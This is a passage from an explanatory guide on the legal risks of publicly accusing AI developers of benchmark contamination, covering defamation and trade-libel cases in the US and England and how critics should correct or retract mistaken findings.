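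The court dismissed the case without deciding which side's claims about the babies were correct. It held that authors aren't liable for false advertising if they draw conclusions from genuine data, describe their data and methods accurately, and write about a question on which scientists legitimately disagree. It added that ONY's claims were especially weak because the authors had disclosed the study's shortcomings and Chiesi's sponsorship.

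In the Third Circuit case *Pacira Biosciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.* (2023), Pacira, which makes a painkiller, sued over journal articles that called its drug "not superior" to standard local anaesthetics. It complained of cherry-picked studies and a flawed method. The court said these complaints concerned whether the conclusion was reliable, not whether it was a statement that could be proved true or false. The court did not give scientific articles blanket immunity, and it noted that a conclusion based on falsified data may be grounds for a lawsuit.

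Neither ruling fits a contamination report perfectly. Whether a drug is "superior" depends on how one weighs mixed evidence, but "Model X trained on these 12 questions" describes a past event that a search of the company's data could confirm, so a court might well treat it as a statement of fact. The Third Circuit also relied on the journal's readers being specialists who could assess the data, which most readers of a viral post cannot do. Critics are better protected, and inform readers better, when they state the model's output as fact and its exposure to the questions as a conclusion drawn from that output.

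The law also distinguishes criticism of a product, such as "the model's score is unreliable," from criticism of a company, such as "the company rigged the test." The Third Circuit explains that trade libel protects the reputation of a product, whereas defamation protects that of a person or company. In New Jersey, a company suing for trade libel has to prove malice and financial loss.

### The Gino ruling and the cost of winning

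Francesca Gino's lawsuit against the Data Colada bloggers tested the same principles on an accusation of misconduct. The bloggers had questioned the Harvard Business School professor's data, and she denies falsifying anything. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that a federal judge dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024. A contract claim against Harvard went ahead.

Slashdot's *Court clears researchers of defamation for identifying manipulated data* quotes the judge as describing the material the bloggers sent to Harvard as their "subjective interpretation of the facts available to them". Harvard had separately sent retraction notices to journals. The judge wrote that these did not directly accuse Gino of fraud and disclosed their basis at length, according to Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor’s Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024). A contamination report with careful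 wording and full data would resemble those documents. (Slashdot's headline goes a little too far, because dismissing a libel claim doesn't establish that anyone manipulated data.)

A closer parallel to an AI dispute may be a drug company's lawsuit against neuroscientists who had told the US Food and Drug Administration of "grave concerns" about the company's laboratory studies. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the libel claim, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Magistrate Judge/Zoologist Recommends Dismissal of Drug Company's Libel Claim Against Scientists*.

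Even a successful defence is expensive. Donors gave more than $378,000 to the bloggers' legal defence, according to an article reposted by Nesenoff & Miltenberg (2024), Gino's law firm at the time. *Francesca Gino wins a round in her continuing courtroom drama* (Poets&Quants, 2025) reports that the judge later refused to penalise Gino for suing, even though he had found the defamation claims "weak". A large AI company could keep a weak case going for much longer than one professor could, so a critic without an employer's backing should get legal advice before naming anyone.

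### English law, and stricter rules for competitors

In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires any claimant to show serious harm to its reputation. For a business that trades for profit, harm counts as serious only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss. A start-up that lost its main customer over the accusation might pass this test, but a large developer whose sales didn't change might not.

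If the company passes, the critic has to prove a defence, such as truth or honest opinion. For honest opinion, the statement must indicate what the opinion is based on. The Act also protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals unless the author acted with malice. This protection does not cover blog posts or unreviewed preprints.

A competitor faces stricter rules when it advertises. The Lanham Act, a US federal law, lets companies sue over false or misleading factual claims in advertising. The law professor Tushnet (2023) observes in *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims* that courts seem to treat a scientific claim as opinion if it addresses experts and discloses the details, but as fact if it appears in ordinary consumer advertising. The Third Circuit cites a case in which claims in a sales brochure were grounds for a lawsuit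 because they addressed customers instead of a journal's readers. It also notes that an advertiser can sometimes lose because the studies behind its claim aren't reliable enough, the same argument that failed for Pacira.

If an AI company publishes a careful paper on a rival's contamination and then puts "their scores are contaminated" on a sales slide, the slide is much riskier than the paper. ONY lost its complaint about Chiesi's promotional material partly because the material reported the article's conclusions accurately, and the Second Circuit said that distorting them would have made the case harder. The slide should therefore state the paper's exact claim, with its qualifications.

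### Where a lawful statement is still unfair

Courts avoid judging scientific methods, so the law protects much careless work. If ONY's allegation was correct, the doctors left out the one comparison that would have explained their result, but they still did nothing unlawful. A critic who runs a bad detector on one company's model and discloses the method may be just as safe legally. But the critic has still wronged the company if an afternoon spent testing the detector on models known to be uncontaminated would have exposed the error.

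The headline "Accused of cheating" is another example. It was literally accurate, because someone had made the accusation, but a hurried reader would conclude that there was evidence of cheating. Disclosing the facts further down the page doesn't help the company much if hardly anyone reads that far.

The legal test for harm can also exclude the weakest targets. A small firm that gives its model away may be unable to show serious financial loss under the English Act, even if a false report makes researchers who use the model stop trusting the firm. Such a firm deserves as much care as a company with a large legal department, and arguably more.

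If a lawyer objects to a sentence, it is better to cut the claim back to what the critic can prove, or to report only the problem with the benchmark. A critic worried about legal risk may be tempted to hint at "a certain leading lab" instead, which lowers that risk but casts suspicion on other leading labs.

### Correcting the record

Some reports will be wrong despite all precautions, and others will go out of date. A critic should plan for this before publishing by keeping a list of everyone who received the finding.

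When a correction is necessary, the critic should tell the developer first, then write to the journalists who covered the story, any register that holds an entry, and researchers known to have relied on the finding. Buyers who received a private warning need a private correction, because they may never see the public one.

Scores and findings also spread through automated systems. EvalEval describes how the site Hugging Face stores a model's scores in the model's files, shows them on the model's page and copies them into the benchmark's leaderboard. Outsiders can submit scores through a pull request. A withdrawn score could therefore survive in places its developer doesn't control, and someone has to look for the copies.

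The correction should be as prominent as the accusation. If the accusation named the company in a headline, the correction should too, and the critic should publish it from the same account and put a notice at the top of the original page. Almost nobody will notice a quiet edit to the final paragraph. If a serious objection will take a week to check, the critic should immediately post a notice that the finding is under review.

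Each edition of the report needs a version number, a date and a short list of changes. Older editions should stay available, because deleting a mistaken report leaves its copies circulating without an explanation. Anyone who cites a finding should also give the version. Sainz and colleagues' paper, for instance, describes the CONDA database as it stood on 23 June 2024, so later corrections to the database won't change the paper's tables.

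What to write depends on what has changed:

| What happens | What the critic should do |
|---|---|
| The developer withdraws the score | Add the date at the top, and keep the finding, because other sites may still show the old score |
| The developer publishes a recalculated score | Link to it, and explain how the developer chose which items to remove |
| The developer releases a new model | State that the finding covers only the old version until someone tests the new one |
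| The model stops reciting the test | Report the change, and add that the score may still be inflated |
| The developer denies the finding without evidence | Add the denial and leave the finding unchanged |
| New evidence supports exposure but not inflation | Withdraw the inflation claim and keep the exposure claim |
| The finding turns out to be wrong | Retract it, explain the error, and recheck every other finding that used the same method |

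A developer that fixes a problem should be credited as visibly as it was blamed. An article that still describes Soofi S as contaminated, without mentioning that the consortium withdrew the affected scores, is out of date, and its publisher should correct it even though the original finding was true.

Retraction is the hardest correction to make because the critic's own reputation is at stake. If a detector flagged five companies and the finding about one fails because the comparison questions differed in style from the benchmark questions, the other four findings probably share the fault. The critic should immediately mark all five as under review, without waiting for the other companies to complain.
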